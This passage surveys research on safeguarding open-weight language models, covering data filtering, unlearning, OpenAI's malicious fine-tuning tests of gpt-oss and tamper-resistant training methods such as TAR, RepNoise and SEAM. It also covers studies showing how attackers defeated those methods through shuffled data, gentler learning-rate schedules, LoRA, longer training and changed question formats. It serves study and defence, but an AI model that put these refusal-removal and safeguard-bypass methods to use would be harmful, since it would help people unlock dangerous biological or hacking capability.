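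A model needs very little new information to stop refusing. It can already write both a refusal and a helpful answer, so the training examples only show it which to choose, and the same lesson applies to thousands of different requests. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. More fine-tuning can remove the wrapper just as easily.

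Facts have to be learned more or less one at a time. Suppose a model lacks 1,000 unrelated facts and takes a multiple-choice test with one question on each and four options per question. If it learns 500 of the facts, it answers those questions correctly, but this doesn't help with the other 500, so it guesses them and its expected score is 62.5 per cent. The example exaggerates the difficulty because real facts are less independent, and a model that knows general biology can work some of them out.

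A holder may be able to supply missing facts in the prompt instead of training them into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 test questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave models the relevant summary with each question. Models trained on filtered data did well because the summaries contained the answers. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers add that someone who can find the right text could often read it without a model's help.

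#### How much filtering is enough?

OpenAI filtered some data for gpt-oss too, but the effect was much weaker. It reused an earlier model's filters to remove hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Its researchers then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. After both were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove a whole subject, whereas halving a dataset can leave plenty of other documents with the same facts.

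Filtering also seems to work less well on conduct than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from another group that had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, requires no precise information, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. Their hypothesis fits with how easy it is to change a persona. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised a related objection in the Financial Times report: a model trained without dangerous material may fail to recognize when someone is using it maliciously.

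The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and weak by current standards, and even the unfiltered one had little knowledge of the subject. The test shows only that these particular attacks failed, and a stronger attack might have succeeded sooner.

#### Distillation after unlearning

Filtering has to happen before pretraining. A developer that has already trained its model can instead try unlearning, which means training the model to stop showing some piece of knowledge. But unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the weights, where fine-tuning can revive it, as the circuit-breaking result illustrates.

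Distillation might remove the knowledge that suppression leaves in a model's weights. The developer first suppresses the knowledge in a teacher model, then trains a student model from scratch on the teacher's outputs. Knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't affect its outputs can't reach the student.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a proof of concept by Lee and colleagues (2025), who suppressed capabilities by distilling models on filtered data and also found that the student models resisted fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues' largest models had 500 million weights, and their fine-tuning attacks lasted up to 500 steps, a twentieth of the number in *Deep Ignorance*. A much longer attack on a much larger model could turn out differently.

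The method would take a developer far more compute than ordinary unlearning, just as distillation takes a holder far more compute than fine-tuning. But it would give the developer an advantage that doesn't depend on stopping anyone from training the model. The developer could keep the original teacher and still use its knowledge, while a holder would have only the student and would need to find the missing text elsewhere.

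### Adding frontier capability

In August 2025, OpenAI published biology and cybersecurity tests of the larger gpt-oss model after what it called malicious fine-tuning. The tests are an unusually direct measure of what a well-funded holder of the weights could do.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers then used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which gave the imagined attacker better tools than most real ones would have.

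For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while answering. They combined public datasets with internal ones, including material OpenAI had created with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. They also had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert mistakes into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

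They compared the result with o3 and, for biology, with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge about biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
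| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

In biology, much of the improvement came from ending refusals and adding web search. The original model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give any. The fine-tuned model scored higher than human experts on those answers, but was still worse than them at finding errors in protocols.

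Cybersecurity training improved the model very little. The gain on professional challenges was small enough to be chance, and none of the other methods OpenAI tried added more than four percentage points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so anti-refusal training could not reveal any hidden ability. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early. These are general weaknesses in long tasks, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such tasks.

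#### What the test implies for a well-funded holder

OpenAI started from almost the same weights that it later published and used its own expertise, but still could not turn gpt-oss into o3 by further training. This fits the claim that anyone holding open weights can in principle do whatever the developer can, because a holder with the same resources would have faced the same difficulty. OpenAI's lead came from already having o3, whose weights it kept private and which it could use to make training data for the weaker model.

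The budget in the threat model also shows how much a developer's know-how can be worth. At $2 per chip-hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million. A seven-figure budget might pay for one complete run, yet OpenAI assumed that the attacker could not train such a model. A team without OpenAI's know-how may also have to pay for failed runs, and two failed runs of the same length would raise the total to $12.6 million.

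OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Their datasets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try further pretraining on the biology text they had filtered out. Their comparison with other open models is biased in the opposite direction, because they maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The other models might have done better with the same fine-tuning, and gpt-oss would then have added less to what was already available.

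OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release. It asked outside reviewers to check its method, including METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations and called six urgent. It later judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, which was to set clear criteria for rating a model's capability "High". In biology, that rating means roughly that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below "High", but did not disclose the thresholds it had used. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request and says the edit did not change its conclusions.

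METR also points out that the study left out the case of a biotechnology start-up that might retrain the model on a large scale for legitimate reasons and then publish the new weights. Other holders could build on that work for free. A developer that bases its risk estimate on one attacker's budget therefore leaves out what attackers can get from richer holders who share their results.

#### Later open models

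Newer open-weight models have overtaken these results. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic work (long tasks in which a model uses tools). Both of those closed models are much newer than o3.

Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cybersecurity tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gives the model's score on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, as 84.5 per cent, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two did better on ExploitBench, which also requires models to exploit the flaws. Z.ai reported these scores itself, but Anthropic also tested the model and, according to Stokel-Walker, found that it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts.

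In late 2026, a holder can download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has hacking ability that OpenAI's researchers could not train into gpt-oss a year earlier. For most holders, the practical way to gain frontier capability is to wait for someone else to publish it. Z.ai's success doesn't prove that OpenAI trained gpt-oss badly, because GLM-5.3 is a different and later model, and Z.ai may have used far more cybersecurity data.

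It is uncertain how far open models lag behind closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues put the lag at six to twelve months in 2025. The International AI Safety Report, as NPR summarizes it, puts it at less than a year, and Epoch AI's average since January 2026 is four months. These estimates cover different periods and measure ability in different ways. Even a few months can matter. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws may stay ahead of attackers who rely on open ones.

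Waiting also works only while some developer is willing to pay for the training and publish the result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, then released them under the MIT License. If Z.ai had kept them, holders of the GLM-5.2 weights could not have demanded them.

### How long does know-how stay scarce?

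Developers can try to keep their methods private. OpenAI, for example, described its malicious fine-tuning only in broad terms and did not release the resulting models. That makes the work harder to repeat, but only until other people find and publish a similar method.

Abliteration shows how quickly know-how can spread. Arditi and colleagues published their finding in 2024, and Heretic automated the process in 2025. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that the work once required a senior data scientist at a leading AI company, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. His company profits from concern about such tools, but the Financial Times test supports his main point.

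Training a frontier model takes far more know-how than modifying one with free software, which doesn't supply the data or the chips. For less demanding changes, people who hold the weights gain options over time. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that nobody can withdraw open weights after release, so holders can try any method invented later on their existing copies.

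## How do tamper-resistant safeguards try to make weights hard to retrain?

Anyone holding the weights can remove ordinary refusals in minutes. A tamper-resistant safeguard is a change the developer makes to the weights before release so that later tampering fails, takes more effort or damages the model. To achieve this, the developer has to publish weights that are a poor starting point for other people's training.

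Tamper-resistant safeguards try either to prevent the model from learning the harmful behaviour or to make it lose so much general ability while learning that it becomes useless. Zloczower and colleagues call these strategies anchoring and self-destruction. They class twelve of the fifteen defences in their survey as anchoring and three as self-destruction, though some use both.

### Self-destructing models

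The oldest of the fifteen comes from *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). Despite the title, its models block learning rather than destroy themselves. The goal is to make adapting a model to a harmful task as hard as starting from scratch, which is the most any safeguard can achieve.

Henderson and colleagues measure how much help an attacker gets from the published weights:

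advantage = best score from the published weights − best score from random weights

Both scores come from training on the same small number of examples, with the same budget for trying out settings. Suppose an attacker with 50 examples reaches 80 per cent accuracy starting from the published weights and 60 per cent starting from random ones. The published weights then give the attacker a 20-point advantage, which an ideal safeguard would reduce to zero or less.

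Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), trains a model on how it will respond to later training. At each step, the developer simulates a short attack of K training steps and then adjusts the original weights to reduce

loss = ℓ_d(θ) − (1/K) × [ℓ_h(θ₁) + ℓ_h(θ₂) + … + ℓ_h(θ_K)]

Here θ is the set of weights the developer will publish, and θ₁ to θ_K are the weights after each step of the simulated attack. ℓ_d is the loss on a task the developer wants to keep, and ℓ_h is the loss on the harmful task. Because of the minus sign, the developer lowers its own loss by raising the attacker's.

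Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model that sorts texts into categories. The model was supposed to identify people's professions, but not their gender, from professional biographies. A model with random weights could learn to identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for MLAC to remove. The researchers therefore made the task harder by replacing all the pronouns with "they" or "their".

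When a question has only two possible answers, a model that is always wrong is as useful to an attacker as one that is always right, because the attacker can reverse its answers. MLAC therefore adjusts the attacked model's outputs in the attacker's favour before measuring the harmful loss.

The researchers trained a model with MLAC for 50,000 steps, then tried to retrain it to identify gender. They fine-tuned it for up to 1,000 steps and tried 50 combinations of settings to find the best attack. The protected model learned the task hardly better than one with random weights, although the attacks simulated during MLAC training had lasted only 16 steps. An older method that removed gender information without simulating fine-tuning gave no noticeable protection.

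The model still identified professions well, but MLAC had trained it on that task. Henderson and colleagues did not test whether people could still adapt it to other useful tasks. The developer also has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted the idea to a model that writes text. They call their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). For dangerous knowledge, it works as follows:

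1. The developer applies an initial safeguard, which makes the model do badly on the forbidden subject but doesn't have to survive fine-tuning.
2. In an inner loop, the developer copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy on forbidden text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. The developer checks how well the attack has worked at several points along the way, using forbidden text that the attack did not train on.
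4. From these checks, the developer calculates a gradient for making the attack less successful, and from ordinary text a second gradient for preserving the model's general ability.
5. In an outer loop, the developer uses both gradients to update the original weights, discards the attacked copy and returns to step 2.

The outer loop reduces this quantity:

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

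As before, θ stands for the weights to be published. The function attack(θ) gives the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks the developer simulates. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack has failed. D_TR is the forbidden text used to measure that loss, and D_retain is ordinary text. The two λs are constants that set how much each part counts.

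The second loss, which holds ordinary ability steady, is an average over ordinary texts x:

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The other term sums the squared differences between the model's activations on x, h_θ(x), and its activations on x before tamper-resistance training, h_θ₀(x). This penalizes any change in how the model processes ordinary text, even if its predictions remain good.

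Calculating exactly how a change in the published weights would affect the end of a 64-step attack takes a great deal of computation, so TAR approximates it by assuming that the end point shifts by the same amount as the published weights. Suppose a simulated attack moves one weight from 1.00 to 1.30, where the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss is −2. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a λ of 1, the developer raises the original weight from 1.00 to 1.02 and assumes that the same attack would now end at 1.32.

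#### Choosing what to do to the attacker

MLAC is designed to make the attacker's prediction loss as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, the model learned to resist only the beginning of an attack, with the loss becoming enormous in the first few steps but staying low in the later ones.

For dangerous knowledge, TAR therefore maximizes entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

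entropy = −[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …]

The tamper-resistance loss is the negative entropy of the model's token probabilities. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Meta model used in the experiments, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so entropy is highest when each token has a probability of 1 in 128,256. The prediction loss is then about 11.76 for any text, compared with 1.39 for a model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter. With this objective, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

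For refusals, TAR uses direct preference optimization, a loss that falls as the model makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The simulated attacker trains the copy to comply with harmful requests, and the outer loop adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than comply.

#### What each part contributes

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained versions without some of the parts. Guessing gives 25 per cent on all the tests in the table.

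| Version | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Full TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The initial safeguard suppresses hazardous knowledge in the released model, and training against simulated attacks prevents most fine-tuning from restoring it. Both steps also reduce the model's general knowledge. Lowering λ_TR, the weight given to tamper resistance, from 4 to 1 raised general knowledge accuracy to 62.5 per cent, but it also raised biosecurity accuracy after an attack to 39.9 per cent.

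### The claims for TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 26 fine-tuning attacks on biosecurity knowledge and 24 each on chemical security and cybersecurity. The attacks usually ran for 500 steps and differed in training text, learning rate, batch size and optimizer. Some used LoRA. The test questions came from the WMDP project and covered only a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

| Subject | General knowledge, without and with TAR | Subject accuracy without TAR | Average after attacks on TAR |
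|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% → 54.7% | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% → 56.5% | 47.8% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% → 60.7% | 46.4% | 28.6% |

On average, TAR was a large improvement over the other methods in the biosecurity comparison, the best of which ended at 61.3 per cent, but its results varied widely between attacks. Of the 26 attacks, 18 left the model at 30 per cent or less, while the other eight raised it to between 43 and 68 per cent. The two LoRA attacks were among the most successful. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance depends on which attacks its training includes.

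The researchers could repair some of these weaknesses. One kind of attack, which mixed training on ordinary and forbidden text, had brought accuracy on an earlier version to 58.7 per cent. After they added a similar attack to the simulations, accuracy fell to 29.7 per cent. So a developer can fix a known weakness, but must find it before release.

TAR substantially weakens a model's ordinary abilities. The biosecurity version scored 12.6 points lower on general knowledge than the original model, losing nearly a third of the original's margin over guessing. When TAR resisted an attack, the attacked model also did poorly on general knowledge, so TAR has some of the effect of self-destruction even though it is mainly meant to block learning. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this damage as the attacker's problem, but warn that an innocent user could harm a model by fine-tuning it on data that happened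 to include forbidden text.

Fine-tuning on unrelated subjects still worked. When the researchers trained the biosecurity version on economics texts, its accuracy in economics rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its accuracy in biosecurity rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 per cent.

The results for refusals were much weaker. The researchers attacked each model by fine-tuning it for ten passes through 541 conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. Afterwards, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded against TAR 63.9 per cent of the time (the paper's text gives 61.7, but its table gives 63.9), compared with 72.5 per cent for the same Llama model with ordinary refusal training. Before the attack, the prompts succeeded more often against TAR (31.4 per cent) than against the model with ordinary training (14.7 per cent). TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench,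 a conversation test marked out of ten, from 8.1 to 6.3.

#### Hundreds of steps or thousands?

Versions of the TAR paper differ on how much retraining the safeguard can withstand. An earlier preprint, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), reports 28 attacks, most lasting 1,000 steps and some lasting 5,000. Its results section claims robustness against attacks "as strong as 5,000 steps", but its abstract mentions only hundreds. The version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, consistently claims robustness to hundreds of steps and uses 500 as the standard attack length.

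Between the two sets of experiments, the researchers found that the ordinary text they used to preserve the model's abilities was contaminated. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced this on October 14, 2024, on *tamper-resistance*, the project's code page. According to the ICLR version, the text contained a significant amount of forbidden material. One part of TAR had therefore been training the model to keep knowledge that the other part was meant to block, and some prompts could bring out this knowledge without any fine-tuning. The researchers cleaned the data and trained a new model, and say they no longer observe this weakness.

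They also found a software error that had made the tests too easy. The test attacks had been using training examples in orders that TAR had already encountered in its simulations. With the error corrected, the model's resistance was consistent for about 500 steps and varied from run to run after that. TAR is therefore best judged by the claim that it resists hundreds of steps of retraining, which is still well beyond the 64 steps of the simulated attacks.

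### Adding noise to harmful representations

RepNoise, by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, tries to remove the information an attacker would build on. When a model reads a harmful text, its activations represent what the text is about. RepNoise trains the model to replace those activations with something close to random noise. Its loss has the form

L_align(θ) − β × L_h(θ) + α × R_purge(θ; D_h)

L_align is the ordinary loss for keeping a model safe and useful. L_h is the prediction loss on harmful answers, and it has a minus sign because RepNoise is designed to raise it. R_purge measures how far the activations on the harmful texts D_h are from noise. The constants β and α set the importance of the last two terms.

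RepNoise calculates R_purge with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the difference between two collections of points:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(a, z)

Here a and a′ are activations from harmful texts, z and z′ are samples of random noise, and k measures how similar two points are. If the activations have the same distribution as the noise, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

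Noise can hinder training because the gradient for a weight depends on the input it multiplies. In the two-weight model from earlier, an input of 3 and an error of −3 gave a gradient of 2 × (−3) × 3 = −18. If the input were −3 and the error the same, the gradient would be +18, and the two gradients would cancel. In a language model, each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, so if noise makes them vary at random, the attacker's training steps will tend to push the weights in conflicting directions.

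The title of one 2024 version of the RepNoise paper stated that representation noising "effectively prevents" harmful fine-tuning. The title of the version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, calls it a "defence mechanism" instead. In refusal tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, harmful prompts succeeded against the RepNoise model 18.8 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 74.5 per cent afterwards. The model scored 6.2 on MT-Bench. These tests used an older Llama model for RepNoise than for TAR, so comparing the scores does not isolate the effect of the two methods.

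### Turning harmful training against the model

SEAM is a self-destruction defence by Yuhui Wang, Rongyi Zhu and Ting Wang. It links harmful and ordinary tasks so that training on one damages the other. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write its loss in three parts, which together come to

sim(g_h, g_b) − log CE(y⁻) + λ × CE(y⁺)

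Here g_h and g_b are the gradients of the prediction loss on harmful answers and on benign text. The function sim is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CE is cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss. SEAM raises it for harmful answers y⁻ and lowers it for refusals y⁺, and λ sets how much the refusals count.

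For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its harmful gradient is (3, 4) while its benign gradient is (−3, −4). An attacker with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weights by (−0.03, −0.04) to lower the harmful loss. The effect on the benign loss is approximately

(−3) × (−0.03) + (−4) × (−0.04) = 0.25

The ordinary loss rises by 0.25, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it gets better at harmful ones. If the benign gradient were (4, −3), at right angles to the harmful one, the same step would leave ordinary performance roughly unchanged.

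SEAM's designers claim that training for harmful goals will inevitably degrade general performance. The loss sets the gradients for harmful training and general performance against each other at the published weights, but both gradients change as the weights move, so the loss alone cannot guarantee that they stay opposed during a long attack. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of TAR and SEAM and found that such safeguards generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions, even before any attack.

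### Four kinds of loss

Zloczower and colleagues sort the fifteen defences by their aim and by the form of their loss. They find four templates for the loss, each based on its own assumption about what an attacker will do.

| Template | Loss | What the developer prepares for | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-alignment basin | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_c(θ) | Changes up to a certain size | Vaccine, VAA |
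| Harmful-information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | Training that relies on the model's existing representations | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead defence | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) | A short simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | Harmful training that also affects ordinary ability | SEAM, SDD |

L_align is the sum of a safety loss, L_s, and a loss on ordinary tasks, L_c. In the first row, δ is a change to the weights or activations, and Δ is the set of changes the developer considers. The developer looks for the most harmful change in Δ and trains the model to remain safe despite it. Vaccine, for instance, disturbs the model's activations while training it to refuse.

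A look-ahead defence simulates an attack and applies a penalty, R, to what the resulting model, θ′, can do. This method can serve either aim. In TAR, the penalty is high if the attack has succeeded. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversations with a fixed error token, so an attacker who follows that path gets a useless model.

A coupling trap links a model's harmful performance to its ordinary performance without simulating an attack. SEAM creates this link through gradients, while SDD uses training examples that teach the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. SDD's designers expect an attacker who trains away these answers to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

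The templates simplify the individual methods. For example, Zloczower and colleagues state that every defence they surveyed includes a loss on ordinary tasks, but Kuo and colleagues describe SEAM as having no separate loss of this kind and relying on the refusal examples to keep the model useful. The survey also leaves out spectral methods, which change the weight matrices directly to slow training.

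### The developer faces the same resistance

The losses in all four templates use weights, example texts, random noise, simulated attacks and constants, but no secret. A developer who hardens a model with TAR gets no key for switching the protection off. Even the random vectors in TAR's initial safeguard would not work as a key, because anyone with the weights can run the model on forbidden text and see where its activations end up.

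A tamper-resistant safeguard also makes retraining harder for the developer, if the developer starts from the published weights. If the safeguard raises the number of training steps needed for some change from 500 to 5,000, the developer needs 5,000 steps too. This is inferred from the form of the losses, because the experiments tested how well the models resisted attackers, not how easily their developers could correct them.

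A developer could easily need such a correction if it blocked knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, then found that the model had become useless to vaccine researchers. Restoring the harmless knowledge could require training on texts that resemble the blocked material. Tamirisa and colleagues' warning to innocent users would then apply to the developer too. The economics test suggests that training on unrelated subjects would still be possible.

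The developer knows which attacks it simulated, so it could try one it left out. This advantage is only know-how, and Tamirisa and colleagues shared theirs by publishing their code and a list of their simulated attacks. Henderson and colleagues suggest that future designs might hide self-destruct triggers inside a model. A developer could keep such a trigger secret, but MLAC doesn't have one.

The developer can avoid the resistance only by starting from a checkpoint saved before the hardening. If a change takes 500 steps from that checkpoint and 5,000 from the published weights, anyone with only the published weights needs 10 times as many steps as the developer. The developer must then harden the changed model again before publishing it with the same protection. TAR's biosecurity version took 750 rounds of the outer loop, with one 64-step attack per round. That is 48,000 simulated training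 steps, or 96 times as many as in a standard test attack, not counting the work of measuring each attack and updating the original weights.

The unprotected checkpoint also has to stay private. The TAR experiments started from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which anyone could already download. An attacker could have ignored the hardened version and fine-tuned Meta's original. TAR could have protected this model only if Meta had applied it before the first release and kept the unprotected weights private.

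## Did those safeguards hold when attackers changed their methods?

From 2024 onwards, several groups of researchers attacked published safeguards in ways the designers had not tried, and most of the safeguards failed. Some changes were as small as shuffling the training examples. However, one safeguard held on one model, and some attacks damaged the model they were supposed to exploit.

An adaptive attack is one the attacker chooses after seeing the defence. Most attacks in these studies were milder, because the researchers took standard methods and changed one thing at a time. A determined attacker could combine the changes.

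### Running the same attack again

Qi and colleagues re-tested RepNoise, which turns a model's activations on harmful text into noise, and TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. They downloaded the designers' own protected models and attacked them only with fine-tuning, which both safeguards were built to withstand.

RepNoise's designers reported that their model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their software presented the examples in the same order every time, so repeating the test gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published result was within the range they found, so the designers had reported it accurately. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as the same Llama 2 model without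 RepNoise.

TAR had a similar problem. Its designers reported that two attacks on biosecurity knowledge had failed completely and that a third had raised the model's accuracy to about 45 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, and the unprotected model scores about 70. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, the best run of each raised accuracy above 60 per cent. Part of the difference may come from a software error, later corrected by TAR's designers, that let the test attacks present examples in the same order as TAR's own training.

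Zhang (2025) independently reached much the same conclusion in a master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Zhang found that models with TAR resisted tampering better than models with no safeguard, but that the same attack could succeed from one starting point and fail from another.

Unreliable attacks are a small obstacle to someone who can repeat them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

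1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works one time in five has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 89 per cent chance in ten. The attacker needs five attempts on average, so a safeguard that defeats 80 per cent of attempts multiplies the time needed by five. If each attempt takes 20 minutes on one chip, the average total is an hour and 40 minutes.

An average over many attacks can be misleading because an attacker who knows which method works can use it every time. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined averaged its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one method on one dataset. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, which largely broke the safeguard.

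Qi and colleagues' attacks lasted 1,000 steps, so their results are stronger evidence against TAR's original claim of 5,000 steps than against the "hundreds of steps" that Tamirisa and colleagues claimed in 2025.

### Small changes to the attack

Qi and colleagues also varied the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the training text and the format of the test questions.

| Change to the original test | Effect on RepNoise | Effect on TAR |
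|---|---|---|
| Shuffled examples, five runs | Worst runs almost as harmful as the unprotected model at two of three learning rates | Best run of each attack above 60% accuracy |
| Widely used training software | As vulnerable as the unprotected model | Attacks generally steadier and more successful |
| Different learning-rate schedule | Not reported | Most of the lost accuracy returned consistently |
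| Harmless training text | 100 examples largely restored harmful answers | Most of the lost accuracy returned |
| Different question format, no training | Not reported | First version rose from about 25% to above 45%; the patched version did not |

The schedule result suggests that TAR may have depended on attackers starting training too abruptly, a problem that standard techniques for stabilizing training already address. Under the original settings, the first few training steps on the protected model produced extremely large gradients, and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that the oversized updates broke the model, which would explain why some attacks failed. With a gentler start, the jump largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly.

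Training a model on harmless text tests whether a safeguard removed knowledge or only hid it, as the WikiText test did for circuit breaking. Training a model protected by RepNoise on 100 ordinary questions and answers restored most of its ability to answer harmful questions, so the ability must have remained in the weights.

The evidence for TAR is less clear. Qi and colleagues trained the protected model on text they consider irrelevant to biological weapons, which TAR's designers had used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. But the designers had found forbidden material in an early version of that text. If some remained, the attack may have taught the model part of the information it appeared to recover.

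Changing the question format required no training. TAR's designers had measured accuracy by checking which of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into the model's usual chat format, let it answer freely, and had people or another model decide which option each answer matched. The first published version of TAR then scored above 45 per cent, so it had kept much more biosecurity knowledge than the standard test suggested.

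### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps the same method but continues for longer. They built six defences into each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. To give four of the defences a fair chance, they first searched for settings that reduced harmfulness while preserving ability. They then fine-tuned every model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, with three passes through the set at each of three learning rates. This made 72 attacks on defended models, with 21 measurements during each.

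StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request. All 72 models gave more harmful answers at the end than at release, with scores rising by an average of 0.372. The increases ranged from 0.022, where the safeguards almost held, to 0.520, where they failed.

On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528. Other models gave more varied results at the same learning rate:

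| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable. The attack on VAA in Qwen3 made the model only moderately harmful and removed nearly half its measured ability. The only defence that clearly held was VAA on Zephyr, which withstood the attack at all three learning rates. However, VAA had already made the model much weaker than the undefended Zephyr, which started with an ability score of 0.664.

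These attacks were longer than those in earlier tests, but still short. Each lasted 3,375 steps and used 27,000 examples, counting repeats. If an example averaged 200 tokens, the attack would take about 11 minutes by the compute formula used earlier, so VAA might still fail against someone willing to run the attack for a day. In research on deceptive inputs, Carlini and colleagues had recommended checking for this by doubling the attack's length. If the longer attack is more successful, the first test was too short.

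Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with one dataset, and tested six of the fifteen defences in their survey. They did not test RepNoise or TAR.

### Searching for the strongest attack

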